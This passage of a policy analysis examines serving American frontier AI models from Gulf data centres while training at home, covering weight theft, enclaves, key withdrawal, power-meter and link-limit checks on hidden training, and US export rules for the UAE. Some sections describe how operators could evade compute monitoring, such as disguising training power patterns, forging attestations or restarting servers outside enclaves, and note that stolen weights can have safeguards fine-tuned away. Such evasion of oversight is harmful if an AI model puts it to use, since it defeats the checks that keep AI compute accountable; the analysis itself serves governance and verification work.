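The difficulty is finding customers for the older model, since a host government could run a free open model such as Kimi K3 instead. The American model is worth paying for only if it is better than the free ones, and in that case it is still worth stealing. The approach works only while closed American models are far enough ahead for an older one to beat the best open ones.

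Smaller models have the same problem, and thieves can move them faster. A 100-gigabyte model takes 13 minutes to send at 1 gigabit per second. A developer could use a small model in Riyadh for routine requests and pass the hard ones to a frontier model in the United States. This would keep the frontier weights at home, but it wouldn't suit customers whose data can't leave Saudi Arabia.

Withdrawing the keys in a crisis is more promising, though it depends on who acts first. With hourly permission checks, the developer can shut down every copy in Riyadh within an hour of a coup or an invasion. Installing an interposer would normally require switching the server off, which clears the weights from its memory. The server would need the key again to restart the model, and the developer could refuse to provide it.

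A host that had installed its equipment months earlier would already have the key, so withdrawing the key later would achieve nothing. The method also fails if the key server is inside the enclave in Riyadh.

A host government that seized a site would get its chips, 72,000 of them if the site had 1,000 racks. If it obtained the weights as well, it could start running the model immediately, whereas a thief elsewhere would first have to find suitable hardware.

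Using fewer sites lowers the risk of theft if it also means fewer operators and host governments. In the invented example, going from ten operators to two cuts the yearly risk from 4.5 to 1.8 percent. Combining ten Saudi sites into one barely changes the risk of theft, because the same operator and government still have access, and it creates a larger target for drones. The choice of hosts therefore matters more than the number of sites. The developer can serve users in other countries remotely.

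### What training at home still protects

Someone who stole a served model could run it for any purpose, remove its safeguards through fine-tuning and work out its architecture from the file. They wouldn't get the training data, the code, or the tasks and graders the developer used for reinforcement learning. They also wouldn't get the records of failed experiments, which might save a rival months of work.

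These are what a rival needs to build the next model, and a stolen model becomes outdated quickly. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, and the efficiency gains that Egan cites make each operation about 2.8 times as productive each year, then a year later new frontier models will be trained with the equivalent of 14 times as much compute as the stolen one.

That estimate assumes the thief can't improve the model. A state with a large cluster and good researchers could train it further and use it to help write training code. The better the stolen model is at AI research, the less protection the developer gets from keeping its methods at home.

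Training at home also lets the developer use a new model before anyone else can. The developer would lose some of this head start if it sent unreleased weights abroad to generate rollouts for reinforcement learning.

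## Holding a foreign site to serving only

A developer that generates rollouts in Riyadh is doing part of its training there, even though the machines only run inference. A serving-only rule therefore has to define which work it forbids, and someone has to be able to check what a site is doing.

### Hard cases

A Saudi bank might want the developer to adapt a model to its records, which can't lawfully leave the country. Fine-tuning would change weights on site, but it would produce a version for one bank, which wouldn't contribute to the next frontier model unless the developer took it back to the United States. Developers often use a cheaper method called low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. A rule that forbids only changes to the original weights wouldn't cover this method.

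Synthetic training data raises the opposite problem. A released model in Riyadh could write millions of worked solutions to maths problems, which the developer could then use in Virginia to train a successor. No weights would change in Riyadh, and the work would look the same as answering customers. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the company Prime Intellect whose fine-tuning data included reasoning written by DeepSeek's R1. The maths portion was 78 billion tokens. One busy serving rack, at about 4.3 billion tokens a day, could write that much in 18 days.

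Research experiments can involve either training or serving. Researchers often test an idea by training small models, which changes weights on site, but they send home the knowledge of whether the idea worked. Other experiments, such as tests for dangerous abilities before release, run a model without changing its weights, but they put an unreleased model abroad.

| Work at the foreign site | Do weights change there? | Does the result feed a frontier model? |
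|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning for a local customer | Yes | Usually not |
| Generating synthetic training data | No | Yes, if the developer trains on it |
| Training small experimental models | Yes | Indirectly, through what researchers learn |
| Testing an unreleased model | No | Indirectly |
| Generating rollouts | No, but new weights keep arriving | Yes, directly |

### How much reinforcement learning could move abroad

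Rollouts matter most because they can take up so much of the computing. Generating one token takes about 2N operations, where N is the number of parameters the model uses for that token, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Training on a token takes about 6N operations, with 2N to run the model forwards and about 4N to work backwards and find how each weight should change.

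The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained by Cursor, a maker of programming tools. The model has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token. Generating a token therefore takes about 64 billion operations, and training on one takes about 192 billion.

If a developer generates k tokens for each token it trains on, generation takes 2k/(2k + 6) of the operations. Developers throw away many rollouts, so k tends to be above 1. In *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025), a model wrote 16 answers to each problem. If all the answers to a problem were right, or all were wrong, comparing them taught the model nothing, so the software kept generating until it had enough useful answers. Generation took about 4.5 times as many operations as training, so k was about 13.5.

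Generation takes an even larger share of the chips, because chips run further below their rated speed when they generate text than when they train. The last column assumes 10 percent of rated speed for generation and 30 percent for training. Both figures are within the ranges Epoch AI uses for reinforcement learning and pretraining.

| Tokens generated per token trained on (k) | Generation's share of operations | Generation's share of chip time |
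|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 4 | 57% | 80% |
| 13.5 | 82% | 93% |

The formula leaves out some computation, such as processing long prompts, but real allocations are in the same range. For INTELLECT-3, Prime Intellect used 44 of its 60 machines, or 73 percent, to generate rollouts.

A rule that banned only weight updates at foreign sites would let developers move abroad half or more of the chips they use for reinforcement learning. Pretraining would stay in the United States, so the effect on training as a whole depends on how much of it is reinforcement learning.

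### Systems that already spread rollouts across sites

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, in 2025. A trusted cluster updated the weights while volunteers around the world generated the rollouts on their own machines. Sending each new 62-gigabyte set of weights to the volunteers took 14 minutes on average. The cluster rarely had to wait, because the volunteers worked with weights that were at least two steps old. In tests on a smaller model, using weights up to four steps old did no visible harm.

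INTELLECT-2 was only slightly better than the model it started from, scoring 78.8 on a 2024 maths contest against that model's 76.6. The run is good evidence that the method works, but not that it can produce a frontier model. Prime Intellect trained the successor, INTELLECT-3, on a single cluster of 512 chips.

Composer 2 is a more commercially relevant example. Cursor generated its rollouts on clusters it ran with Fireworks AI in the United States and Europe. After every training step, the training cluster uploaded the changes in the weights to ordinary cloud storage. Each inference cluster downloaded the changes and rebuilt the full weights, without a direct connection to the training cluster.

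Reinforcement learning changes the weights only slightly at each step, so Cursor could compress each update to a few gigabytes. A five-gigabyte update takes less than seven minutes to send at 100 megabits per second. The same design would work with a cluster in the Gulf.

Other systems make it even easier to separate the work. *TensorHub* (2026) put the training chips in one data center and the rollout chips in another. Each rollout chip initially waited 7.8 seconds for new weights. With better routing, only the first pair had to wait for the transfer between data centers, and that took 2.5 seconds. *ROSE* (2026) borrows chips from a serving cluster and keeps the rollout model loaded beside the models that serve customers. An inspector at a site run this way couldn't tell serving machines from training machines by their location.

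### Approved software and approved models

Two parties might break a serving-only rule. The American developer might generate rollouts in Riyadh, or Humain might train its own models on chips it had promised to use for serving. The developer controls the software in the enclaves and Humain controls the building, so checking one party often reveals nothing about the other.

Washington could require the developer's key server to accept only programs from an approved list, none of which could update weights. This would keep training programs out of the enclaves. It would not prevent the site from generating rollouts or synthetic data, because the same program that serves customers can generate them.

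The list would also depend on the developer's honesty, since the developer runs the key server. A government agency or independent auditor could instead keep a register of released models, each identified by a hash of its weights. The approved program would load only weights on the register.

A register would be much better at stopping rollouts. A serving site might load a new model every few weeks, whereas the INTELLECT-3 run produced new weights about every 25 minutes. An auditor would notice the difference from the hashes alone. The developer could try to disguise the updates as ordinary requests, but the program would need code to apply them, and an audit should find that code. The register still wouldn't stop the site from generating synthetic data with a released model.

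*Beyond Training* (2026) rates how ready various ways of governing inference are, and describes attestation of inference in enclaves as near-term. The hardware exists, but outsiders can't get the attestations through developers' interfaces. Certificates for each output, and cryptographic proofs that a particular computation produced it, still need research. Researchers have forged attestations on Intel and AMD machines, and anyone who can do this can also defeat the approved list and the register.

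### Limits on the links between racks

Chips that answer text requests exchange much less data than chips in a pretraining run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore describes limits on how much data can enter or leave a group of chips as especially promising. With a low enough limit on each rack, hundreds of racks couldn't efficiently train one model together.

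This would be most useful against an operator that wanted to pretrain a large model, but it would not prevent fine-tuning inside a single rack. Seventy-two H100s running at 30 percent of their rated speed would perform roughly 10^24 operations in a year. That is about a hundredth of the Diffusion Framework's threshold for a controlled model, but more than enough for most fine-tuning. The same number of newer chips would perform several times as many operations.

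The limit would not stop rollouts either, because they leave the site as text. Each step of the INTELLECT-3 run used 4,096 rollouts of at most 65,536 tokens. At four bytes per token, its 352 chips sent out at most about 720 kilobytes of rollouts per second. Five 72-chip racks, each serving 1,000 people, would send out about 1,000 kilobytes per second, so any limit that allowed this much serving would also allow the rollouts.

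A limit on incoming data might work better, since new weights have to reach the site. But developers are getting better at compressing them. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a method that sends only the values that have changed, which reduces the data about 79-fold without losing information. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) claims a reduction of about 100-fold. At 79-fold, an update to a one-terabyte model would be about 13 gigabytes and take nearly three hours to send at 10 megabits per second. A limit that low would slow rollouts, but it would also delay requests from customers who send long documents.

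Link limits are still a proposal, and they would make serving less efficient at sites that use separate machines to process prompts and generate answers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* also warns that progress in distributed training will make many such checks easier to evade.

### Measuring electricity

Training leaves traces in the electricity that chips draw, which an inspector can measure without trusting the operator's software. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) attached a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200. The detection software learned only the current patterns of permitted work (reading prompts, generating tokens and idling) and raised an alarm when the current looked different.

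The software flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods that contained hidden training. In a separate test, it caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had mixed into ordinary serving, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

The recording of permitted work is the weak point, because the operator controls the chip while the inspector makes the recording. Kimpson added 18 periods of training to the 340 periods used to set the alarm threshold. The software then missed one kind of hidden training completely, and the inspector got no warning that it had stopped working. Testing it with undisguised training wouldn't have exposed the problem, because it still flagged more than 99 percent of that training. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording and test the alarm with training that closely resembled what an operator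 might hide.

The experiment covered one chip and a model of 168 million parameters. It also did not test a disguised form of low-rank adaptation that had reduced detection to 43 percent in another group's earlier study. Fine-tuning for a local customer may therefore be harder to detect than Kimpson's main results suggest.

Measuring a whole building's power use would need far fewer sensors. A large training run alternates between calculating and exchanging updates about once a second, and the building's power use rises and falls at the same rate. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses this pattern to identify training runs. In its simulations, a meter that took at least two readings a second detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

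An operator could hide the pattern by varying the amount of work in each step, but the meter would still detect at least 87 percent of runs within a day. Small-scale tests suggest the operator would also need 93 to 267 percent more computing to train an equally good model. These results are encouraging, but Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real site with many chips.

Both methods treat inference as normal, so they probably wouldn't flag a developer's rollouts. They are better suited to finding an operator's secret training run, though they may not remain useful for that either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that as training and inference become more alike, the distinction between them may stop being a reliable basis for regulation.

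### Accounting for every chip

An operator could try to prove that it hasn't trained a model by accounting for everything its chips did. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes chips that sign records of their work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains how such records could support that claim. The operator would show that none of the recorded jobs was forbidden training and that together the jobs used the site's entire capacity, leaving no room for a hidden run.

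The records would have to be nearly complete. At a site with 1,000 racks of 72 chips, 5 percent of capacity is equivalent to 3,600 chips. If that share were unexplained, and even if each chip were only as fast as an H100 and ran at 30 percent of its rated speed, the chips could perform about 7×10^25 operations in a year, or two-thirds of the Framework's 10^26 threshold. Serving sites also have quiet hours, so inspectors would need good evidence that chips reported as idle were idle.

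Inspectors could check the records by rerunning a sample of the jobs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* calls this difficult between rival states, because they would need a data center that both trust. An American agency checking an American model could instead use the developer's own machines in Virginia. The obstacle would be privacy, because the sample would include customers' requests.

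INTELLECT-2 used a version of this check on its volunteers' machines. Each machine saved evidence of its calculations, which slowed generation by about 1 percent. A trusted machine could then verify a text up to 100 times faster than the volunteer's machine had generated it. The check establishes which model generated a text, but not whether anyone will train on it.

Accounting for a whole site is less mature than checking samples. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the hardware framework behind the negative proofs as still in early design.

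### Inspecting the building

Inspectors can count chips, compare serial numbers with shipping records, trace cables and look for servers that somebody has opened. The other checks depend on these inspections, since only someone on site can confirm that a meter is on the right cable or that the list of chips is complete.

Physical inspection is the most established of these methods, but it reveals little about what software ran between visits or why a developer wanted a particular output. It also needs the host's consent. Kimpson compares an alarm from the current sensor to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation but doesn't prove a violation. A serving-only rule would need a similar procedure, including the right of inspectors to enter at short notice.

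### G42's Common Operating Picture

The Abu Dhabi company G42 is developing a system called Common Operating Picture to monitor the American chips in its data centers. The Circuit reported the plan in February in *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips* (2026). G42 intends to build location checks, monitoring and cryptographic tracking into its infrastructure.

According to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, the system tracks every token and workload and gives American partners a real-time view of the chips. It is supposed to continuously confirm that only authorised people and companies use them. The embassy calls the project a pilot, while Middle East AI News' *G42 announces assurance framework project for Pax Silica* describes an "intent to develop" it. Jacob Helberg, a US Under Secretary of State, has praised the transparency it would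 provide and stressed that it is voluntary.

All of these descriptions come from G42 and governments that support the partnership. Nobody independent seems to have published an assessment. The embassy doesn't explain how the tracking works, which American officials can see the results or what happens if G42 turns it off.

The system mainly addresses the fear that Chinese companies will rent the chips. Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) quotes Chris McGuire, who led chip export policy in the Biden White House, calling the UAE a "back door for China". A record of who uses each chip would help with that problem but would not necessarily help enforce a serving-only rule, because an authorised user could train a frontier model. Tracking every workload might reveal training, but the embassy doesn't mention looking for it.

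G42 also has a compliance framework, the Regulated Technology Environment, which Khaleej Times' *US approves advanced AI chip sale to UAE company G42* describes as approved under Commerce Department guidelines. Commerce made its chip approvals for G42 and Humain conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged Commerce to publish the requirements. Without seeing them, outsiders can't judge whether they restrict training.

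### Chips outside the enclaves

An attestation covers only the machine that signs it. Suppose a site in Riyadh has chips equivalent to 100,000 H100s. The American developer uses 60,000 of them in enclaves, and Humain keeps the other 40,000. Even perfect attestations from the developer's chips would not show what Humain's chips were doing. At 30 percent of their rated speed, Humain's 40,000 could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about seven weeks.

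A host state may want to train frontier models itself. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* discusses Gulf ambitions to do so. If the host has agreed only to serve models, inspectors need a complete list of its chips and some way to check the ones that never run an enclave. For those chips, power meters and link limits are more useful than attestation.

Humain could also use the developer's chips for training. A server might run an enclave during the day and restart outside it at night, when fewer people use the model. The weights would be gone from memory, but the chips would be available. The developer would notice that the server had gone offline, though Humain could call it maintenance. Comparing each chip's hours in an enclave with its expected hours of service would make this harder to hide.

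### Training across several sites

A limit on each site also works badly when a developer can combine sites. If a rule capped foreign sites at the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, a developer could combine ten of them across several countries to get the equivalent of 100,000. At full rated speed, that would be enough to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about a month. Inspectors could correctly report that each site was within the limit.

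Pretraining across sites is still difficult because the sites have to exchange updates, though Jaghouar and colleagues cite a method, DiLoCo, that can reduce this communication by up to a factor of 100. Reinforcement learning is easier to divide. *AuroraRL* (2026) explains that one central system sends new weights to scattered rollout machines, which don't need to share updates with each other. A site generating rollouts might therefore have no visible connection to the other foreign sites working on the same model.

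A better limit would count all the computing used for one model, wherever it takes place. Normally only the developer has records of all of it. A regulator could ask for those records and compare them with reports from each site, but the host governments would have to cooperate.

### Three ways to word the rule

| Work abroad | No weight updates abroad | No unreleased weights abroad | No work abroad that feeds a frontier model |
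|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning for a local customer | Forbidden | Allowed only with an exception for customers' versions | Allowed if the developer doesn't reuse the result |
| Synthetic data from a released model | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Training small experimental models | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden if the results inform a frontier model |
| Testing an unreleased model | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
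| Rollouts for a new model | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |

A ban on weight updates is the easiest rule to check from outside, because power meters and link limits are designed to detect or prevent such updates. But it forbids harmless work for the Saudi bank while allowing most of the computing in reinforcement learning to move to Riyadh. It also lets the developer's newest weights go there, so the developer could lose its head start without anyone breaking the rule.

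A ban on work that feeds a frontier model comes closest to what supporters of the split want, and it fits Brookings' broad definition of frontier development. But whether work breaks the rule may depend on what happens later in another country. If a model in Riyadh solves a maths problem for a customer, that is serving, but the same work becomes forbidden if the developer then trains on the answer in Virginia. Developers that learn from customers' conversations would need an exception to operate abroad.

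The American government could enforce this wording at home by auditing the data that goes into training runs. But text doesn't show where the model that wrote it was running, so auditors would depend on the developer's records and on employees willing to report violations.

A ban on unreleased weights avoids most of these problems. The key server could enforce the ban using a register of released models, and the ban would protect the developer's head start. It would also stop most rollouts, because reinforcement learning needs recent weights. INTELLECT-2's servers kept only the last five versions of the model, since the system usually rejected rollouts from older ones. INTELLECT-3 discarded any rollout generated by more than eight versions of the model, and eight versions took about three hours and twenty minutes to produce. A model released weeks earlier would be little use for this kind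 of training, though it could still generate synthetic data.

The rule would need a strict definition of "released", such as having been on general sale in the United States for 30 days. Otherwise, a developer could offer each new version to one friendly customer and then send it abroad. The rule would also need the exception for customers' fine-tuned versions, with a low limit on the computing used for fine-tuning. The Framework's allowance of 25 percent of the computing used in the original training would be far too high.

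This is probably the best of the three rules for American developers, but it doesn't suit a host that trains its own models, because a register of American releases can't control a Saudi model on chips outside the enclaves. For those chips, Washington would have to fall back on a ban on weight updates, written into the chip licence and backed by meters and inspections.

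## What Washington has permitted in the Gulf

A chip licence is the easiest place for Washington to write a serving-only condition, but the most important buyers in the UAE no longer need a licence. Since July 10, 2026, the Abu Dhabi company G42 and eight American technology companies have been allowed to import advanced AI chips into the country in any quantity. The rule that allows this doesn't limit the chips to serving or require enclaves. American officials had discussed security terms with the UAE for the previous two years, and they published few of them.

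### Microsoft's agreement with G42

The earliest of these terms came from a deal between two companies. In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of the UAE's president, controls G42.

Microsoft (2024) called the contract that came with the investment an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement", although only the two companies are parties to it. The companies wrote it in close consultation with both governments, and it covers cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection and customer identity checks.

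A month later, Smith told Reuters that a second phase of the deal might include exporting model weights, though he had no firm timetable. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024), nobody could yet keep weights encrypted while a model was running, and Smith thought promising solutions were at least a year away. One alternative was a "vault within a vault", in which Microsoft would physically separate the part of a data center that held the chips and weights and restrict who could enter it.

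Smith described the problem enclaves are meant to solve, and his estimate was reasonable. By 2026 Asad and Grunseid could serve large models on eight protected Blackwell chips. Microsoft doesn't seem to have said whether it uses enclaves in the UAE.

The agreement's one known limit on training is that G42 would not let Chinese companies use Microsoft's technology to train AI models, according to Microsoft executives. Nothing they described would prevent Microsoft or G42 from training a frontier model in Abu Dhabi. If G42 broke the agreement, Microsoft could impose financial penalties, enforce them through arbitration in London and seize G42's assets in many countries. These measures might deter G42 from leaking weights, but they couldn't recover weights that had already leaked.

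The companies kept the details of the safeguards secret. Michael McCaul, then the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that Congress had not received a comprehensive briefing and said he feared Chinese espionage.

Microsoft also needed export licences for its chips. GZERO Media's *Microsoft gets OK to send chips to the UAE* reports that a licence from late 2024 barred Chinese officials and people under sanctions from Microsoft's facility. GIXtools' *US approves export of AI chips to UAE amid Microsoft-G42 partnership*, a secondhand account that relies on unnamed sources, adds that Microsoft had to stop people linked to the Chinese government from training models on the chips. If that is right, the licence restricted who could train models on the chips without restricting which models they could train.

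### What the Abu Dhabi campus is for

The US and UAE governments made their own agreement a year after Microsoft's. On May 15, 2025, President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt campus of AI data centers in Abu Dhabi, which G42 would build, starting with 1 gigawatt. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in his department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) that American companies would operate the data centers and sell "American-managed cloud services" from them.

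The announcement did not include a figure, but the reported number was 500,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips a year for the whole country. Just Security writes that G42 had sought 100,000 a year, a fifth of that total. American companies would presumably have owned most of the rest.

The campus in the announcement is mainly a serving site. It would offer "latency-friendly services" to the nearly half of the world's population that lives within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE. A signal in optical fibre takes at least 32 milliseconds to travel that far and back, less than a third of the minimum for a round trip between Abu Dhabi and Virginia. The time saved matters mainly for speech.

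A 5-gigawatt campus could do much more than serve the region. When finished, it would have more than two and a half times the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025 for all its work, including training. Half the world's population might eventually need that much inference, but the campus would also be big enough for the leading training run forecast for 2030.

The clearest claim that the campus will train frontier models is still the unnamed administration official's prediction for 2029. The campus's best-known project is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt site that OpenAI is developing with G42, Oracle and SoftBank, according to tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live*. None of these companies seems to have confirmed claims that part of the site will be set aside for training.

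In May 2025 the UAE also promised to take "stringent measures" against diversion of the technology and to work with the United States on checking customers' identities. The campus's computing would go only to large American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers. An American company could train a frontier model there without breaking any of these promises.

### Waiting for chips

Chip exports still needed licences after the May agreement, and Commerce was slow to grant them. Microsoft got one in September 2025. G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain waited until November, when Commerce let each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, a Blackwell-generation Nvidia chip (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*).

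Just Security gives several reasons for the delay. Commerce reportedly pressed the UAE to honour its investment pledges first. The State Department hinted at continuing concerns about sending sensitive technology there, perhaps because of G42's reported ties to Huawei. Members of Congress repeated intelligence warnings about the UAE's relationship with China. None of the publicly reported concerns was about whether G42 would train models or only serve them.

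Even after the approval, chips arrived slowly. The UAE Embassy says advanced American chips arrived in May 2026, presumably meaning G42's, since Microsoft already had some in the country. In April, American and Emirati officials had met in Washington to discuss chip exports and G42's monitoring system. UAE Preferred's *US-UAE AI Acceleration Working Group Deepens ‘Ironclad’ Partnership* (2026) describes that system as a "gold-standard" framework that builds safeguards into the "compute architecture". The published descriptions cover tracking chips and their users, which wouldn't hide model weights from G42 as an enclave is meant to.

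The November approvals were small compared with what the companies wanted but large enough for frontier training. A GB300 performs roughly two and a half times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so 35,000 of them match about 87,500 H100s. They could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 33 days at full rated speed, or in a little over three months at a third of that speed. Only the secret licence conditions could have kept G42 and Humain from using their chips this way.

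### The July 2026 rule

The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) gives the full text of the rule that replaced these licences. Commerce sorts countries into groups that determine which exports need a licence. The rule removed the UAE from two groups for countries that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and put it in Country Group A:5 with Washington's closest export-control partners.

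Commerce was enforcing the chip licence requirement for countries in the missile group but not for those in A:5, so moving the UAE to A:5 would normally have let almost anyone there buy advanced chips without a licence. Commerce instead kept the requirement for the UAE and exempted a list of approved buyers. Some of these buyers can also use an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization, which covers other sensitive goods, including military items.

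| Approved buyer | AI chips without a licence | Strategic Trade Authorization | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None stated |
| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | Yes | No | April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None stated |

Because the government is on the list, any Emirati ministry can now import chips and build its own training cluster. State-owned corporations don't qualify automatically, but Commerce promised to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, a state-backed Abu Dhabi investor. Other companies can ask to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide on each request, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser.

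There is no cap on the number of chips, as Eastland and King point out in *US eases export curbs on UAE, opening door for AI chip sales*. The exemption for G42 and Core42 lasts only nine months unless they become American companies or Commerce renews it, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026). But the rule does not require G42 to give back the chips it has bought if the exemption expires. Until April 2027, the main limits on its purchases are how many chips Nvidia can supply and how many G42 can pay for and house.

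The UAE Embassy says the campus's first 500 megawatts will come online in 2026. Just Security estimates that 35,000 chips fill a 100-megawatt data center, so 500 megawatts would be enough for about 175,000 GB300s. Running at a third of their rated speed, those chips could finish a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 20 days.

The rule contains no terms on training, inference, model weights or enclaves, so OpenAI and G42 could each train their next model on their own chips in Abu Dhabi. The Diffusion Framework was meant to prevent either company from doing this.

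Permission doesn't guarantee that anyone will build a training cluster. Before the war with Iran, connecting a 100-megawatt data center took about 22 months in the UAE and about two years in the United States, according to a model by two Just Security contributors. They then assumed a six-month wartime delay, a 10 percent rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and war insurance costing 0.5 percent of capital spending a year. Under those assumptions, a data center in the UAE earns less than one in the United States. The March 2026 strikes on Amazon's sites suggest that the delay and added costs could be greater than assumed.

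### Did Washington drop its security conditions?

The administration presented the rule as a reward for an ally. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner, its support in the war with Iran and its commitment to preventing diversion of American technology. The UAE also reaffirmed a promise to match its domestic AI investments with investments in American AI infrastructure. According to the rule, an American export control officer works in the UAE alongside local authorities.

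Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* reports that the UAE helped by carrying out dozens of airstrikes and intercepting hundreds of missiles. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told Congress that the rule was "one of the most significant achievements of the administration".

Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, replied that being a good partner against Iran doesn't show that a country can keep a data center secure. Just Security charges that G42 can now buy chips and host frontier models without the security conditions Commerce had attached to earlier shipments. It adds that the UAE appears to have made no new security commitments in return.

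The charge is correct for future purchases, because a buyer that doesn't need a licence doesn't have to accept a licence's conditions. It is harder to judge how much protection disappeared, since Commerce never published those conditions. It is also unclear whether they still apply to chips that G42 received before July. The UAE's promises from May 2025 may still stand, but Commerce can't enforce them by refusing the next licence. It could threaten not to renew G42's exemption in April 2027, or amend the rule sooner.

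One of the critics' main worries was that Chinese companies could rent the chips remotely. The November 2026 rule has probably reduced that risk by limiting such rentals. The limit should apply to G42 too, because the July rule kept Commerce's restrictions on particular uses and users in force even for approved buyers, and Holland & Knight counts the limit among those restrictions. The limit does not protect American model weights from G42 or the Emirati government.

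Chris McGuire, the former White House official who called the UAE a back door for China, also warned that sales there would worsen the shortage of AI chips in the United States and slow the country's own build-out. His objection also matters for the split between training at home and serving abroad, because American training clusters can't use the chips that go to Abu Dhabi, and only more production by Nvidia would make up for them.

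Democrats in Congress accuse the administration of corruption. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoon and others agreed to buy 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, for $500 million. The White House denies any conflict of interest. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) notes that the rule itself contains no evidence that the investment influenced Commerce. A letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website cites a Politico report that the White House went ahead although government staff had warned of major security risks.

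### Training and enclaves in the public terms

| Instrument | Does it bar frontier training? | Does it require enclaves? | What is secret or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–G42 agreement, 2024 | Not publicly; G42 may not let Chinese firms train | Not publicly | Detailed safeguards |
| Microsoft's chip licences, 2024 and 2025 | Not publicly; reported limits on Chinese users | Not publicly | Full licence conditions |
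| US–UAE agreement, May 2025 | Not in the announcement | Not in the announcement | Detailed terms, which the announcement doesn't give |
| Chip approvals for G42 and Humain, November 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | The "rigorous security and reporting requirements" |
| UAE rule, July 2026 | No | No | Any private promises by the UAE |

The secret conditions could have included a ban on frontier training, but a strict enclave requirement seems less likely. Commerce measured the November approvals in GB300s, which pair Blackwell chips with Nvidia's Grace processor, and Grace lacks confidential computing. G42 or Humain could have met such a requirement only by buying different systems, such as Blackwell servers with Intel or AMD processors.

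So far, Washington's public terms in the Gulf don't require companies to train models in the United States or to serve them abroad inside secure enclaves. The terms are mainly meant to keep chips and computing away from China. An official with only that goal would have little reason to object to an American company training in Abu Dhabi, or to hide American model weights from G42.

### American models already in the UAE

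American companies already serve their models from the UAE. In November 2025 Microsoft reported that its licences had let it accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s there, an older chip, and would let it ship the equivalent of 60,400 more in the form of GB300s. It said it was using chips in the UAE to provide its own models and those of OpenAI, Anthropic and others.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced its own version, called inference residency. Customers who choose it have their prompts processed only on AI chips inside the UAE. The United States and Europe were the only other regions to have it. According to OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*, it was open to eligible customers of ChatGPT Enterprise (for organisations) and ChatGPT Edu (for educational institutions), and to developers whose software connects to OpenAI's models through its API. It doesn't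 cover ordinary ChatGPT users.

At first, the UAE had only GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.6 was already available elsewhere. By the end of October, OpenAI had replaced GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT with GPT-5.5 and Luna, one version of GPT-5.6. By late November, about three months after the UAE started with GPT-5.2, OpenAI listed the whole GPT-5.6 family. OpenAI doesn't give security as its reason for starting with older models, and a shortage of chips or the work of setting up a new site could explain the delay equally well.

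OpenAI's promise covers the work done on AI chips, and quite a lot can still happen outside the country:

- Ordinary processors elsewhere may extract the text from PDF and Word files that customers upload.
- Requests may pass through foreign computers for routing, and logins and analytics may also run abroad.
- Account details, billing records and logs without customers' content may be stored abroad.
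- Anything sent to a web search provider or another company's app falls under that company's rules.

Customers who want inference residency must turn on a separate setting that keeps their saved conversations and files in the UAE. Still, a bank whose records can't lawfully leave the country might not be able to upload them as a PDF. OpenAI tells customers who need stricter controls to ask about its plans, which it is still developing.

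To run the GPT-5.6 models in the UAE, OpenAI must have complete working copies of their weights there, possibly compressed. Microsoft's statement suggests that weights from both OpenAI and Anthropic were in the country by November 2025.

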